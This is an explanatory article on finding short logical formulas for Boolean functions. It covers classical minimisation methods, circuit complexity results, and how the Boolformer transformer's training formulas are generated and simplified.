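# Transformers that turn truth tables into short logical formulas, and what they offer interpretability

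## What does it mean to describe a black box with a short formula?

Boolean symbolic regression is the task of finding a logical formula, made of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, that reproduces the behaviour of a system with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. Chip designers face a similar task when they look for the smallest set of components that does a given job. Biologists use such formulas to model genes that switch one another on and off, and some machine learning researchers hope to replace opaque predictors with readable rules. Since 2023, researchers have also trained neural networks to take examples of a system's behaviour and write a candidate formula.

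With a black box, an observer can record the output for any given input but cannot see, or cannot follow, how the system produces it. A sealed chip is a black box because nobody can look inside. A large neural network is usually one too, because even an owner who prints out every weight (the numbers that training adjusts) can't tell why the network turned down a particular loan application.

### Functions, tables and formulas

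If every input is a bit, 0 or 1, and the output is a single bit, the box computes a Boolean function, which is a rule that gives one output bit for every combination of D input bits. The most direct way to write down such a function is a truth table, which lists all 2^D combinations with the output for each. The table has four rows for two inputs, 1,024 for ten, and more than a billion for thirty.

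A comparator, for example, is a standard part of computer processors. A 5-bit comparator receives two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 31, and outputs 1 when a is greater than b and 0 otherwise. Their bits are labeled a₁ to a₅ and b₁ to b₅, from most significant (worth 16) to least (worth 1). With ten input bits, the truth table has 1,024 rows. In one of them, a is 10110 (22), b is 10011 (19), and the output is 1.

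Someone who had only those 1,024 rows, with the columns unlabelled, could predict the box's output perfectly by looking it up, and might never notice that the box compares two numbers. A neural network trained on the same rows would make the comparison no easier to notice, since it would store the function as many decimal numbers. A compact formula lets a reader see which inputs matter and how they combine, work out which change would flip a given output, and compare the rule with the one the designer intended. According to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), the main appeal of the approach is that the same expression makes predictions and can be analysed. *Symbolic regression for defect interactions in 2D materials* (2025) adds that a formula can extend beyond the data behind it, provided that it has captured the underlying law. A complete truth table already covers every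 possible input, so that advantage matters only when some of the rows are missing.

A short formula is not necessarily easy to understand. A formula that agrees with the black box on every row of the truth table describes what the box computes but does not establish how, because many different mechanisms can produce the same truth table.

A formula here is a tree whose leaves are input variables, and the same variable may appear on several leaves. Each inner node is an AND or OR gate that joins two branches, any branch may carry a NOT, and the root gives the output. The size of a formula is its number of AND and OR gates. Complexity theorists often count the leaves instead, as *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds* (2023) does. There is always one more leaf than there are gates, because each gate merges two branches into one.

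This count excludes NOTs. Leaving them out is harmless because De Morgan's laws let us push them all down to the leaves without changing the number of other gates. For example, NOT (x AND y) equals (NOT x) OR (NOT y). Each leaf then holds a literal, which is a variable or its negation.

### Three formulas for one comparator

The laziest formula for the comparator copies the truth table. Of the 1,024 rows, 32 have a equal to b. The remaining 992 split evenly, because swapping the two numbers turns every row with a greater into a row with b greater. So the output is 1 on 496 rows. For each of those rows, write an AND of all ten literals that is true on that row and on no other, which takes nine gates. Then join the 496 terms with 495 ORs:

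496 × 9 + 495 = 4,959 gates.

An OR of ANDs like this is called a disjunctive normal form, or DNF. Every Boolean function that outputs 1 for at least one input has a DNF, and this row-by-row version is just the truth table in another notation.

Most of its conditions are redundant. If a₁ is 1 and b₁ is 0, then a is greater whatever the other eight bits are, so the single term (a₁ AND NOT b₁) does the work of 256 rows. Now suppose that the second bit decides: a₂ is 1 and b₂ is 0. The first bit must then not favour b, which means that either a₁ is 1 or b₁ is 0. That "either/or" cannot go inside an AND of literals, so the DNF needs two terms, one containing a₁ and the other containing NOT b₁. When the third bit decides, there are two higher bits with two options each, hence four terms. The number keeps doubling:

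1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 terms.

A term in which bit k decides has k + 1 literals, two for bit k and one for each of the k − 1 higher bits. The formula therefore has 1×2 + 2×3 + 4×4 + 8×5 + 16×6 = 160 leaves and 159 gates.

No DNF for this function is smaller. The comparator is unate, meaning that each input can push the output in only one direction: raising a bit of a can only raise the output, and raising a bit of b can only lower it. The smallest DNF for such a function is unique and contains every correct term that would become wrong if any literal were removed. The comparator has exponentially many of these terms. Two-bit numbers show why they cannot be merged. The output should be 1 when a = 11 and b = 10, and also when a = 01 and b = 00. A single term covering both rows could mention only the bits on which they agree, a₂ = 1 and b₂ = 0. But it would also output 1 when a = 01 and b =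 10, where a is the smaller number.

The way out is to drop the OR-of-ANDs layout and nest. Let G₅ be the comparison of the last bits alone, and let Gₖ be the comparison of everything from bit k downwards:

G₅ = a₅ AND NOT b₅

Gₖ = (aₖ AND NOT bₖ) OR ((aₖ OR NOT bₖ) AND Gₖ₊₁)

In words, a is ahead at this bit, or it is not behind at this bit and is ahead on the rest. Each of the first four bits needs four gates (two ANDs and two ORs) and the last bit needs one, so G₁, the whole comparator, has 4 × 4 + 1 = 17 gates. Multiplying out the brackets gives exactly the same 31 terms as before. The nested formula is shorter because it contains the condition "not behind at this bit" once per bit, while the DNF lists every combination of ways of not being behind.

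The gap grows quickly with the number of bits. For n-bit numbers, the same derivations give n·2ⁿ·(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 gates for the row-by-row DNF, n·2ⁿ − 1 for the minimised DNF and 4n − 3 for the nested formula.

| Bits per number | Rows in the table | Row-by-row DNF | Minimised DNF | Nested formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 23 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4,959 | 159 | 17 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 522,239 | 2,047 | 29 |

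### Formulas and circuits

Unlike real hardware, a formula cannot use an intermediate result twice. In a circuit, which is a loop-free network of gates, one gate's output can feed several later gates. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) defines a formula as a circuit of two-input gates in which every gate feeds at most one other.

This restriction doesn't affect the nested comparator, which uses each Gₖ only once, but it does affect parity. The parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. For two bits it is the exclusive or, XOR, which takes three gates: (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y). Here x and y each appear twice. To get the parity of four bits, take the XOR of each pair, then the XOR of the two results. A circuit computes each of these three XORs once, for 9 gates. *Lower Bounds for the Size of Nondeterministic Circuits* (2015) includes a proof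 that the minimum for n-bit parity is 3(n − 1) gates, which is 9 for four bits.

In a formula, each pair's XOR has to be written out in full both times the final XOR uses it. Four copies with four leaves each make 16 leaves and 15 gates. Whenever n is a power of two, this construction gives n² leaves, and a classic lower bound by Khrapchenko, which *The Average Sensitivity of Bounded-Depth Formulas* (2015) relies on, rules out any smaller formula. The difference is modest at four bits, where the circuit has 9 gates and the formula has 15, but at 64 bits the circuit has 189 and the formula has 4,095. A large formula size is therefore weak evidence that a function is complicated, since a simple circuit may still compute it.

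Chip-design software mostly works with and-inverter graphs (AIGs), which are circuits containing only two-input AND gates and inverters (NOT gates). In an AIG, x OR y becomes NOT (NOT x AND NOT y), which uses one AND gate, so the 17-gate comparator becomes an AIG with 17 ANDs.

### Searching for a formula, and writing one

In ordinary regression a person chooses the shape of an equation, say a straight line y = mx + c, and the computer finds the numbers m and c that fit the data best. In symbolic regression the computer also searches for the shape, looking for an expression that is simple and fits well. John Koza popularised the idea in 1992, and for a long time the usual method was an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate formulas and repeatedly mutates and recombines the better ones. Physicists are among the main users. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic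 Regression in the Physical Sciences* (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) lists deriving effective theories and fitting empirical laws among its uses. Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which he worked out by hand from tables of observations, are the standard example of what such a search should find.

The Boolean version uses AND, OR and NOT instead of plus, times and sine. It has no numerical constants to tune, so the only task is to find the formula's structure. Success is also easier to define than in physics. Given the full truth table, a formula for the comparator is correct if it matches all 1,024 rows and wrong otherwise.

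A transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, instead writes a formula one token at a time, where each token is a symbol from a fixed list. At each step the network calculates a probability for every symbol on the list, and a decoding procedure picks one. The network then takes the lengthened sequence into account when calculating the next probabilities. Language models use fragments of words as tokens, but for Boolean formulas the list can consist of just AND, OR, NOT, the variable names and an end marker.

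A tree has to become a sequence before a transformer can write it. The usual trick is to put each operator in front of its branches, which makes brackets unnecessary. The nested comparator for two-bit numbers then reads

OR AND a₁ NOT b₁ AND OR a₁ NOT b₁ AND a₂ NOT b₂

and has 14 tokens. The nested formula for 5-bit numbers has 44 and the minimised DNF has 399, so compactness matters to the network as well as to the reader. Every extra token is another chance to pick a wrong symbol, and a single wrong symbol can change the function.

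Boolformer is a transformer of this kind, built by d'Ascoli, Renard and colleagues (2025) at Apple and EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland. They published their paper, *Boolformer*, in September 2023 and revised it in July 2025. The model takes the truth table of an unknown Boolean function, or a sample of its rows, and outputs a formula written with AND, OR and NOT.

What it writes is a formula in the strict sense, a tree without reuse, so four-bit parity costs it 15 gates at the very best. (In an aside on terminology, d'Ascoli and colleagues allow a circuit to contain cycles. The standard definition does not.)

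One of the Boolformer paper's showcase examples is a 5-bit comparator. A footnote compares Boolformer's 17-gate formula with a DNF of "several thousand" gates. That figure fits only the row-by-row DNF, which has 4,959 gates and which no designer would leave unminimised. The minimised DNF has 159 gates, and this fairer comparison reduces the advantage from a factor of about 290 to about nine. The paper's argument that the DNF must be huge because the table has roughly as many 1s as 0s is also flawed. The function that returns its first input is 1 on exactly half of its rows, and its minimised DNF is a single literal. The comparator's DNF is long because the ways of reaching the deciding bit multiply, so the advantage of nesting is real and grows with the width of the numbers. A person who already knows that the box compares two numbers can write the 17-gate formula in a few minutes, but finding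 it from 1,024 unlabelled rows is much harder.

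## Why is a short formula hard to find, and why train a network to guess it?

Most Boolean functions have no short formula. A truth table for ten variables has 1,024 output bits, each 0 or 1, so there are 2^1024 possible functions, or about 10^308. A ten-variable formula written with operators first needs only 13 distinct symbols (AND, OR, NOT and the ten variable names), so there are 13^200, or about 10^223, strings of 200 symbols. Shorter strings add less than a tenth to that total. Even if every string were a valid formula and no two formulas computed the same function, fewer than one function in 10^85 would have a formula of 200 or fewer symbols.

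That length is Boolformer's ceiling, because d'Ascoli and colleagues discard training formulas of more than 200 tokens. A formula within the limit has at most 99 gates. We can also count trees instead of strings. With all the NOTs pushed down to the leaves, the number of ways to write a ten-variable formula with s gates is

C(s) × 2^s × 20^(s+1),

where C(s) is the number of tree shapes, each gate is an AND or an OR, and each leaf holds one of 20 literals. By this count, more than 98% of ten-variable functions need over 140 gates. Reusing intermediate results doesn't rescue the typical function either. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost every function of n inputs needs a circuit with on the order of 2^n/n gates, a result that Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2025), in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, contrast with how little anyone can prove about particular functions. For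 specific functions in NP (a class explained below), the best lower bound is only about 5n gates.

Anyone who looks for a short formula is therefore assuming that the function belongs to the tiny minority that are simple. That assumption is safe for a comparator, because people designed it to be simple. When rows are missing from the table, predicting them requires some assumption about the function. *Leveraged Learning* (Chernowitz, 2026) illustrates this with the smallest case, a box with one input bit. The box can compute four functions: constant 0, constant 1, a copy of the input, or its negation. Suppose that input 0 gives output 1. If all four functions were equally likely beforehand, constant 1 and negation remain, and the output for input 1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But a learner who already knew that the box wasn't constant can deduce that it computes negation, so input 1 gives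 0. In larger tables too, if every function is equally likely beforehand, the rows already seen carry no information about the others.

Even when a short formula exists, it can be very hard to find. The 5-bit comparator has one with 17 gates, but the expression above gives about 4 × 10^36 ways to write a 17-gate formula over ten variables, far too many to try.

### Minimising a three-input function

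The older methods are easiest to follow on a small example, such as the function that outputs 1 unless x, y and z are all equal. This function is 1 on six of the eight rows of its truth table, so its row-by-row DNF has six terms of three literals each and uses 17 gates.

Maurice Karnaugh's 1953 method is to redraw the truth table as a grid in which neighbouring cells differ in exactly one input bit, so the columns below run 00, 01, 11, 10. The left and right edges count as touching.

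| | yz = 00 | yz = 01 | yz = 11 | yz = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two neighbouring 1s can share a shorter term. The cells for xyz = 001 and 011 differ only in y, so (NOT x AND z) covers both. A block of four 1s would get rid of two variables, but this grid has none. The designer then looks for the fewest blocks that cover every 1. Three pairs are enough:

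(NOT x AND z) OR (y AND NOT z) OR (x AND NOT y)

This formula has 5 gates instead of 17. The method relies on eyesight, though, and gets awkward beyond about four variables.

Willard Quine and Edward McCluskey turned the idea into a procedure for any number of variables. It starts with the rows where the output is 1 and merges any two that differ in a single bit, replacing that bit with a dash, so 001 and 011 become `0-1`. It then merges the results in the same way until nothing more combines. The patterns left over, called prime implicants, contain no unnecessary literals, like the 31 terms of the comparator's minimised DNF. Our function has six: `0-1`, `01-`, `-10`, `1-0`, `10-` and `-01`.

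The last step is to choose the fewest prime implicants that cover all six rows. Each covers two rows, so we need at least three, and two different choices of three work. Given enough time, the procedure always finds a smallest DNF. But D variables allow 3^D possible terms (59,049 for ten variables), and choosing the smallest cover is itself a hard combinatorial problem.

ESPRESSO, a program from the 1980s, gives up the guarantee in return for speed. It repeatedly adjusts a single set of terms. Suppose the set is `0-1`, `01-`, `1-0` and `10-`. Three terms would be enough, but ESPRESSO can't simply delete one, because each term covers a row that no other term covers. Instead it shrinks terms that overlap. Both `0-1` and `01-` cover row 011, so the first can shrink to 001. Both `1-0` and `10-` cover row 100, so the second can shrink to 101. ESPRESSO then expands terms in new directions. When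 001 grows into `-01`, it also covers 101, so the fourth term becomes redundant. On larger functions, ESPRESSO can still end with more terms than necessary, and it is confined to DNFs. It is still good enough that d'Ascoli and colleagues use it as a baseline for Boolformer.

Exact synthesis removes that restriction. It uses a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical conditions. An engineer picks a number of gates, r, and writes the conditions a circuit of that size must meet. Each gate must take two earlier signals, possibly inverted, and combine them with AND or OR, and the last gate must give the right output on every row of the truth table. Any assignment that satisfies the conditions describes a working circuit. If no assignment does, no circuit with r gates exists, and the engineer tries r + 1.

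No circuit with two, three or four gates computes our function, but one with five does, which proves that the three-term DNF is as small as any circuit. To search for formulas only, the engineer adds the condition that each gate feeds just one other. Each row of the truth table has its own conditions, so each extra input doubles their number, and each extra gate multiplies the number of possible wirings. In practice, the approach tends to stall above about ten gates.

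### What theorists know about the difficulty

Complexity theorists study how running time grows with input size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Here the input is the whole truth table, so a polynomial-time method may take a number of steps polynomial in 2^D, which is exponential in the number of variables D.

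Finding the smallest DNF is NP-complete even so, as William Masek showed in the late 1970s. Rahul Ilango extended the hardness to formulas with any fixed number of alternating AND and OR layers in *Constant Depth Formula and Partial Function Versions of MCSP are Hard*, though his proof uses randomised reductions that take somewhat more than polynomial time. (A reduction translates one problem into another.)

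Nobody knows whether finding the smallest circuit of unrestricted depth is NP-hard. D'Ascoli and colleagues describe this problem, called the Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP), as NP-hard, but the paper they cite, *On the (non) NP-hardness of computing circuit complexity* by Cody Murray and Ryan Williams, explains why that is so hard to prove. *XOR-SE in PTIME* (Jackman, 2026) summarises the result: if MCSP is NP-complete, then EXP ≠ ZPP, which means that some problems solvable in exponential time have no error-free randomised algorithm that is fast on average. A proof that MCSP is NP-complete would therefore also prove EXP ≠ ZPP, which almost everyone believes but nobody has managed to prove in decades.

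Mazor and Pass (2026), in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, restrict the options further by showing that, under cryptographic assumptions they consider believable, an approximate version of MCSP is not NP-hard by Levin reductions, which translate solutions as well as problems. The status of MCSP itself was still open in June 2026. As of 21 November, none of the newest 48 papers in ECCC's *All reports in year 2026* (2026), the listing of a preprint server for complexity theory, proved it hard.

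MCSP is still probably hard. Jackman notes that if it were in P, one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, could not exist, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. So d'Ascoli and colleagues are likely right that no efficient exact method is coming, even though calling the problem NP-hard overstates what anyone has proved. They also mistakenly give NP-hardness as the reason uniformly random functions are hopeless for Boolformer. NP-hardness concerns the time it takes to find a short formula, but a random function of ten variables almost never has one.

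Boolformer writes formulas, so its closest theoretical counterpart is the search for the smallest formula, not the smallest circuit. According to wiki_research's *Minimum formula size problem (MFSP)*, Ilango proved that this problem is not in P if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds. ETH states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying an AND of clauses that each join three literals with OR.

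ETH is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows like n·log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, and Anthropic then published its own. Ilango's theorem is still correct, but because it assumes ETH, it no longer gives any reason to think that the smallest formula is hard to find. The consequences of ETH may still be true, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

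Theorists soon proposed replacements. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a weaker assumption from 1990. For 3-SAT, it rules out running times with exponents such as n^0.99 but allows n/log n, and many of the old bounds still hold under it in slightly weaker form. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers others from a standard assumption about finding groups of mutually connected points in a network.

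Neither paper lists formula minimisation among the bounds it recovers, and a slight loss could matter a lot for that problem. A polynomial-time method can take 2^(cD) steps for any constant c, so a proof that rules out all such methods needs an exponent that grows faster than D. Losing even a logarithmic factor in the exponent can leave it growing no faster than D.

Shuichi Hirahara proved, without assuming ETH, that MCSP is NP-hard under randomised reductions when the truth table is partial, meaning that some rows are unspecified. Carmosino and colleagues describe this as an unconditional strengthening of an earlier ETH-based theorem by Ilango. Hirahara's result concerns circuits, not formulas, but real data usually provide only partial tables.

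NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which was still unproved when Fortnow discussed it on 3 December 2026 in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) has not made exact synthesis faster. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) includes an estimate that the new type of subexponential algorithm gains nothing on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

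### Paying for the search once

Fortnow also remarks that even if P ≠ NP, SAT solvers and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about. Hardness results are about the worst case, and someone who already assumes the functions are simple can hope to do better than that.

The methods described so far start from scratch on each new table. So does genetic programming, the evolutionary kind of symbolic regression, which begins with random formulas for every dataset. A transformer does most of the computation in advance, during training. Training Boolformer takes about a day on four H100 GPUs, and after that it writes a formula in seconds. In one biological benchmark, rival methods, most of them genetic, took up to an hour. Training a transformer is worthwhile for someone with thousands of tables, but not for someone with only one.

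Training is possible because the problem is easy in reverse. Finding a short formula for a truth table may take an astronomical search, but computing the truth table of a formula with ten variables takes at most 1,024 evaluations. A programmer can therefore generate random formulas and compute their tables to collect millions of training examples without any search.

Guillaume Lample and François Charton had used the same asymmetry in calculus in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2020), where they trained a transformer to integrate functions and solve differential equations. Integration is hard but differentiation is mechanical, so they could generate a random function, differentiate it, and use the derivative as the question and the original function as the answer. Boolformer adopts their generator of random expression trees and their operator-first notation.

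In that work the network read one formula and wrote another. Luca Biggio and colleagues, in *Neural Symbolic Regression that Scales* (2021), instead trained a network to read numerical data points and write the equation behind them. It wrote only the equation's skeleton, with placeholders for the constants, and a conventional optimiser then filled in the numbers. In *End-to-end Symbolic Regression with Transformers* (2022), Pierre-Alexandre Kamienny and colleagues, including d'Ascoli, Lample and Charton, had the network write the constants too, which gave the optimiser a good starting point. Boolformer reuses their method of compressing each data point into a single vector, which lets the network take in more points.

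The Boolean version has no constants for an optimiser to tune, so it loses a way to correct small errors. An equation with a slightly wrong constant still gives nearly the right curve, and an optimiser can correct the constant, but an AND cannot be changed gradually into an OR.

The user also gives up the guarantees of the exact methods. Quine and McCluskey's procedure finds a smallest DNF, and exact synthesis proves that no smaller circuit exists, whereas a transformer's formula may be wrong or needlessly long. With the full table, the user can easily check whether a formula is correct, but no comparably fast test can show that a correct formula is the shortest. The approach also still relies on the function being simple, but the training examples now determine what counts as simple. The network can fail on a function that has a short formula if the function is unlike anything the generator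 tends to produce.

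## How are the training examples made?

Each of Boolformer's training examples pairs a formula with its truth table or a sample of the table's rows. D'Ascoli and colleagues draw the formula at random, shorten it and compute the rows. No example comes from a real circuit or dataset, so this procedure alone determines which formulas the network treats as likely.

The task has two versions. In the noiseless version, the network receives the complete, correct truth table of a function with up to 10 variables. In the noisy version, it receives a small sample of rows with some wrong bits, and most of the variables may be irrelevant.

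### Drawing a random formula

The generator has seven steps:

1. Pick the number of input variables, D, uniformly between 1 and a maximum, which is 10 in the noiseless regime and 120 in the noisy one.
2. Pick the number of active variables, S, meaning those that will appear in the formula, and choose at random which ones they are. In the noiseless regime all D variables are active. In the noisy regime S is at most 6.
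3. Pick the number of two-input gates, B, uniformly between S − 1 and 500, and make each gate an AND or an OR with equal probability.
4. Arrange the gates in a random binary tree.
5. Put a NOT on each node with probability 1/2.
6. Fill the B + 1 leaves with active variables. Each active variable gets one leaf, so that none is left out, and the remaining leaves get variables at random.
7. Simplify the result.

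Step 4 is harder than it looks because a simple method can favor some trees over others. Three gates can form one balanced tree, in which the root has a gate on each side, or four chains, in which each gate has at most one gate below it. Suppose a program fills the tree from left to right and chooses between a gate and a leaf at random, with equal odds, except when a leaf would end the tree too early. The balanced tree then comes up one time in eight, while three of the four chains come up one time in four each. These distortions get worse with more gates.

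The procedure that Boolformer borrows from Lample and Charton avoids them by counting. Let T(e, n) be the number of ways to finish a tree that has e open positions and n gates still to place. The next open position becomes either a leaf, which leaves one fewer open, or a gate, which closes one position and opens two. Therefore

T(e, n) = T(e − 1, n) + T(e + 1, n − 1),

with T(e, 0) = 1, and T(0, n) = 0 if any gates are left. In the three-gate example, placing the root leaves two open positions and two gates, and T(2, 2) = 5. Three of those five trees have a gate in the next position and two have a leaf, so the program places a gate with probability 3/5. If it continues in this way, each of the five trees has a probability of exactly 1/5.

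The procedure gives every tree shape the same chance, which produces a mixture of deep, narrow trees and wide, shallow ones, although D'Ascoli and colleagues describe the trees as biased towards shapes that are either narrow or shallow. The height of such trees grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates, so a typical tree with 500 gates has several dozen levels, compared with nine for a balanced tree and 500 for a chain. A typical tree is also lopsided. About half the time, one of the root's two branches is a single leaf.

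Those early leaves stop Boolformer's biggest formulas from tending towards functions that barely depend on their inputs, which would happen if its generator built balanced trees. Broutin and Mailler (2015) proved in *And/Or trees* that if the leaf nearest the root gets ever further away as random trees grow, the formula almost always computes a constant, 0 or 1 for every input. This happens because combining subformulas makes two rows of the truth table less likely to get different outputs. If that chance is d for each of two random subformulas, it falls to d − d²/2 when a random AND or OR joins them. For two rows that differ in half of the variables, d starts at 50%, and nine balanced levels bring it down to 14%. A single leaf directly below the root keeps it at 25% or more, however large the other branch is.

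### Simplifying it

Random formulas are full of redundancy. Suppose that the first six steps produce two variables, four gates and, to keep the example short, no NOTs:

AND(OR(x₁, x₂), OR(x₁, AND(x₂, x₁)))

The second OR always equals x₁, so the formula becomes AND(OR(x₁, x₂), x₁), which also equals x₁. Simplifying therefore removes four gates and x₂, even though step 2 had made x₂ an active variable.

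Both reductions use the absorption law, one of several rules in boolean.py, the Python library d'Ascoli and colleagues use to simplify formulas. They first remove double negations and apply De Morgan's laws. They then run the library's `simplify()` method until the formula stops changing, since one rewrite can make another possible, and finish by repeating the first two steps. They chose boolean.py for its speed. The equivalent function in SymPy, a better-known library, takes exponential time and accepts at most eight variables.

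The library also deletes repeated terms, replaces x AND NOT x with 0, and merges (x AND y) OR (x AND NOT y) into x. But it doesn't factor. It leaves

(x AND y) OR (x AND z)

as it is, with three gates, although x AND (y OR z) needs only two. The training targets are therefore shortened formulas, with no guarantee that they are the shortest.

D'Ascoli and colleagues give three reasons for simplifying. Shorter targets save memory and time, a more standard form is easier for the network to guess, and training on simple formulas encourages it to write simple formulas. (The 2023 version had a fourth reason, which concerned a decoding method that the 2025 version mostly abandons.)

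The most compelling of these reasons is that simplification shortens the formulas. A formula with B gates has 2B + 1 nodes, and with NOTs on half of the nodes it takes about 3B tokens. Without simplification, usually only formulas with up to about 66 gates would fit within the 200-token limit, and only about one draw in eight is that small.

It is less certain whether a more standard form improves accuracy. *Deep Symbolic Regression for Recurrent Sequences* (2022) tested this on transformers that write formulas for number sequences. Simplifying the target formulas lowered the training loss, as one would expect if there are fewer ways to write the same answer, but did not improve accuracy on test problems. The Boolformer paper has no such comparison.

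Step 3 makes every number of gates up to 500 almost equally likely, but simplification makes the distribution very uneven. Much of this is because only formulas with many active variables can stay long. With one active variable, even a 500-gate formula can compute only x, NOT x or a constant. With two, no function needs more than three gates.

Some of those formulas are still too long. There is a 200-token limit because the decoder, the part of the transformer that writes the formula, relates every token to all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the length. Each NOT also takes up a token, so a formula with 99 gates fits only if it has at most one NOT. If half of its leaves are negated, the maximum is 79 gates.

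Discarding longer formulas makes the training set even simpler. Almost no ten-variable function has a formula short enough to be kept, so the distribution can't cover the whole space of Boolean functions, although D'Ascoli and colleagues write that it does.

Simplification is also why Boolformer has no XOR gate. The simplifier works with AND, OR and NOT, so the program would first have to rewrite any XOR in the random tree using those gates, and none would remain in the training examples. Keeping XOR would require rules for simplifying it, which d'Ascoli and colleagues leave to future work.

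### Producing the rows

In the noiseless regime the rest is mechanical. The program evaluates the formula on every input combination and changes nothing.

The noisy regime is meant to resemble real data. A table with 120 binary columns has 2^120 possible rows, and a real dataset can contain only a tiny fraction of them, so each training example has only 30 to 300 rows. The program generates these rows with a random walk on the hypercube, a D-dimensional cube whose corners are the possible inputs. It starts at one corner and gets each new row by flipping each bit of the previous row independently with a fixed probability. It picks a new probability for each example, between 5% and 25%.

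D'Ascoli and colleagues generate the input rows with a random walk, which produces clusters of similar rows. Independent, uniformly random rows would have been easier to generate, but the team avoid them because real inputs are rarely spread evenly over all combinations, and a network trained only on evenly spread rows could do badly on real ones. The walk also slightly resembles a recording of genes switching on and off, where each state is usually similar to the next. Modelling such recordings is one of Boolformer's applications.

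The drawback is that many rows repeat the same information. Six active variables have 64 combinations of values, and 30 independent rows would show 24 of them on average. In a walk with a 5% flip rate, all six active bits have a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of staying the same from one row to the next, so 30 rows show at most nine combinations on average. The data don't determine what the formula should output for the other 55 or more.

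The program then corrupts the rows. It picks an error rate between 0 and 10% for the example and flips every bit, inputs and output alike, with that probability. At the maximum rate, the chance that at least one of six active inputs in a row is wrong is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

Averaged over all the error rates used in training, it is about 25%.

How often a wrong input makes the row misleading depends on the function, because the function may have the same output for the true and the corrupted input. Suppose that all input combinations are equally likely and the error rate is 10%. If the function is the AND of six variables, which is almost always 0, only 11% of the corrupted rows contradict the correct formula. For the parity of six variables, where flipping any one input changes the output, 40% do.

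### What the generator treats as simple

A network trained on these examples learns more than how to read a truth table. It also learns which formulas tend to turn up. During training, it receives a better score the more probability it assigns to the target formula. A network that did this perfectly would give each formula the probability

P(formula | rows) ∝ P(rows | formula) × P(formula).

The last factor is the prior, the probability that the generator produces that formula. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) similarly describes pre-training as turning data into a regression algorithm. Training the same network on examples from a different generator produces a different algorithm.

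In the noiseless regime, P(rows | formula) is 1 if a formula matches the truth table and 0 if it doesn't, so only the prior distinguishes the correct formulas. Both (x AND y) OR (x AND z) and x AND (y OR z) can appear as targets for the same table, and an ideal network would output each as often as the generator does. The training objective doesn't explicitly reward the shorter one, so any preference for short formulas comes from the random draw and the simplifier.

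Mathematicians have studied almost exactly this draw. If we push all the NOTs down to the leaves, a NOT above a gate swaps AND and OR, but each gate was equally likely to be either, so the swap makes no difference on average. What remains is a uniformly random tree with random gates and random literals. For very large trees of this kind, the probability of drawing a given function f behaves like

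P(f) ≈ c / S^(L + 1),

where L is the number of leaves in the shortest formula for f, and c depends on f but not on S. Each additional leaf makes a function roughly S times rarer.

Broutin and Mailler showed that the same law holds for a wide range of random trees, as long as leaves keep appearing near the root. In *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions* (2014), Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues found a very similar law for trees whose gates can have more than two inputs and whose size includes every node. So the preference for simple functions doesn't depend much on how one measures simplicity. The law is only a guide to Boolformer, though, because it describes what happens as the number of gates, and then the number of variables, goes to infinity, while the generator stops at 500 gates and 10 active variables. Longer formulas are also far more numerous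 than short ones, so they can make up a large share of the training set even if each is rare.

In the noisy regime, the prior also favours formulas with few variables. Suppose a table has 120 columns, x₂ happens to be 1 in every row, and the output always equals x₁. The formulas x₁ and x₁ AND x₂ then fit equally well. There are 7,140 pairs of columns but only 120 single columns, so step 2 is about 60 times as likely to choose x₁ alone as to choose exactly x₁ and x₂. An ideal network would therefore assign x₁ a much higher probability. That is usually a sensible guess, but it reflects the generator's settings, not the data. It could easily be wrong for a table from a field where two conditions usually have to hold together.

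"Simple" thus has a narrower meaning for Boolformer than for a person. A comparator seems simple to an engineer because it performs a familiar operation. But it is one of an enormous number of functions with 17-gate formulas, and the generator is no more likely to produce it than one that serves no purpose.

### Would other examples work better?

Evidence from related tasks suggests that the choice of generator strongly affects what a network can solve. Lample and Charton trained one network to integrate using random functions that software had integrated, and another using random functions that they had differentiated. Each was nearly perfect on new problems from its own generator. On the other generator's problems, the first network solved 17.2% and the second 27.5%, even with 50 attempts at each problem. They attribute this to the lengths of the examples. Integrals tended to be longer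 than the functions being integrated in one training set and shorter in the other, and each network learned the pattern in its own set.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) reports a trade-off in program synthesis, where a transformer writes short programs. A model trained on a deliberately diverse set of programs solved about 19% of problems from each of three distributions at the first attempt. A model trained on programs chosen for the variety of their behaviour reached 30.5% on problems from its own training distribution. This suggests that a Boolformer generator tuned to one application could beat a general one there, but would perhaps make the model less versatile.

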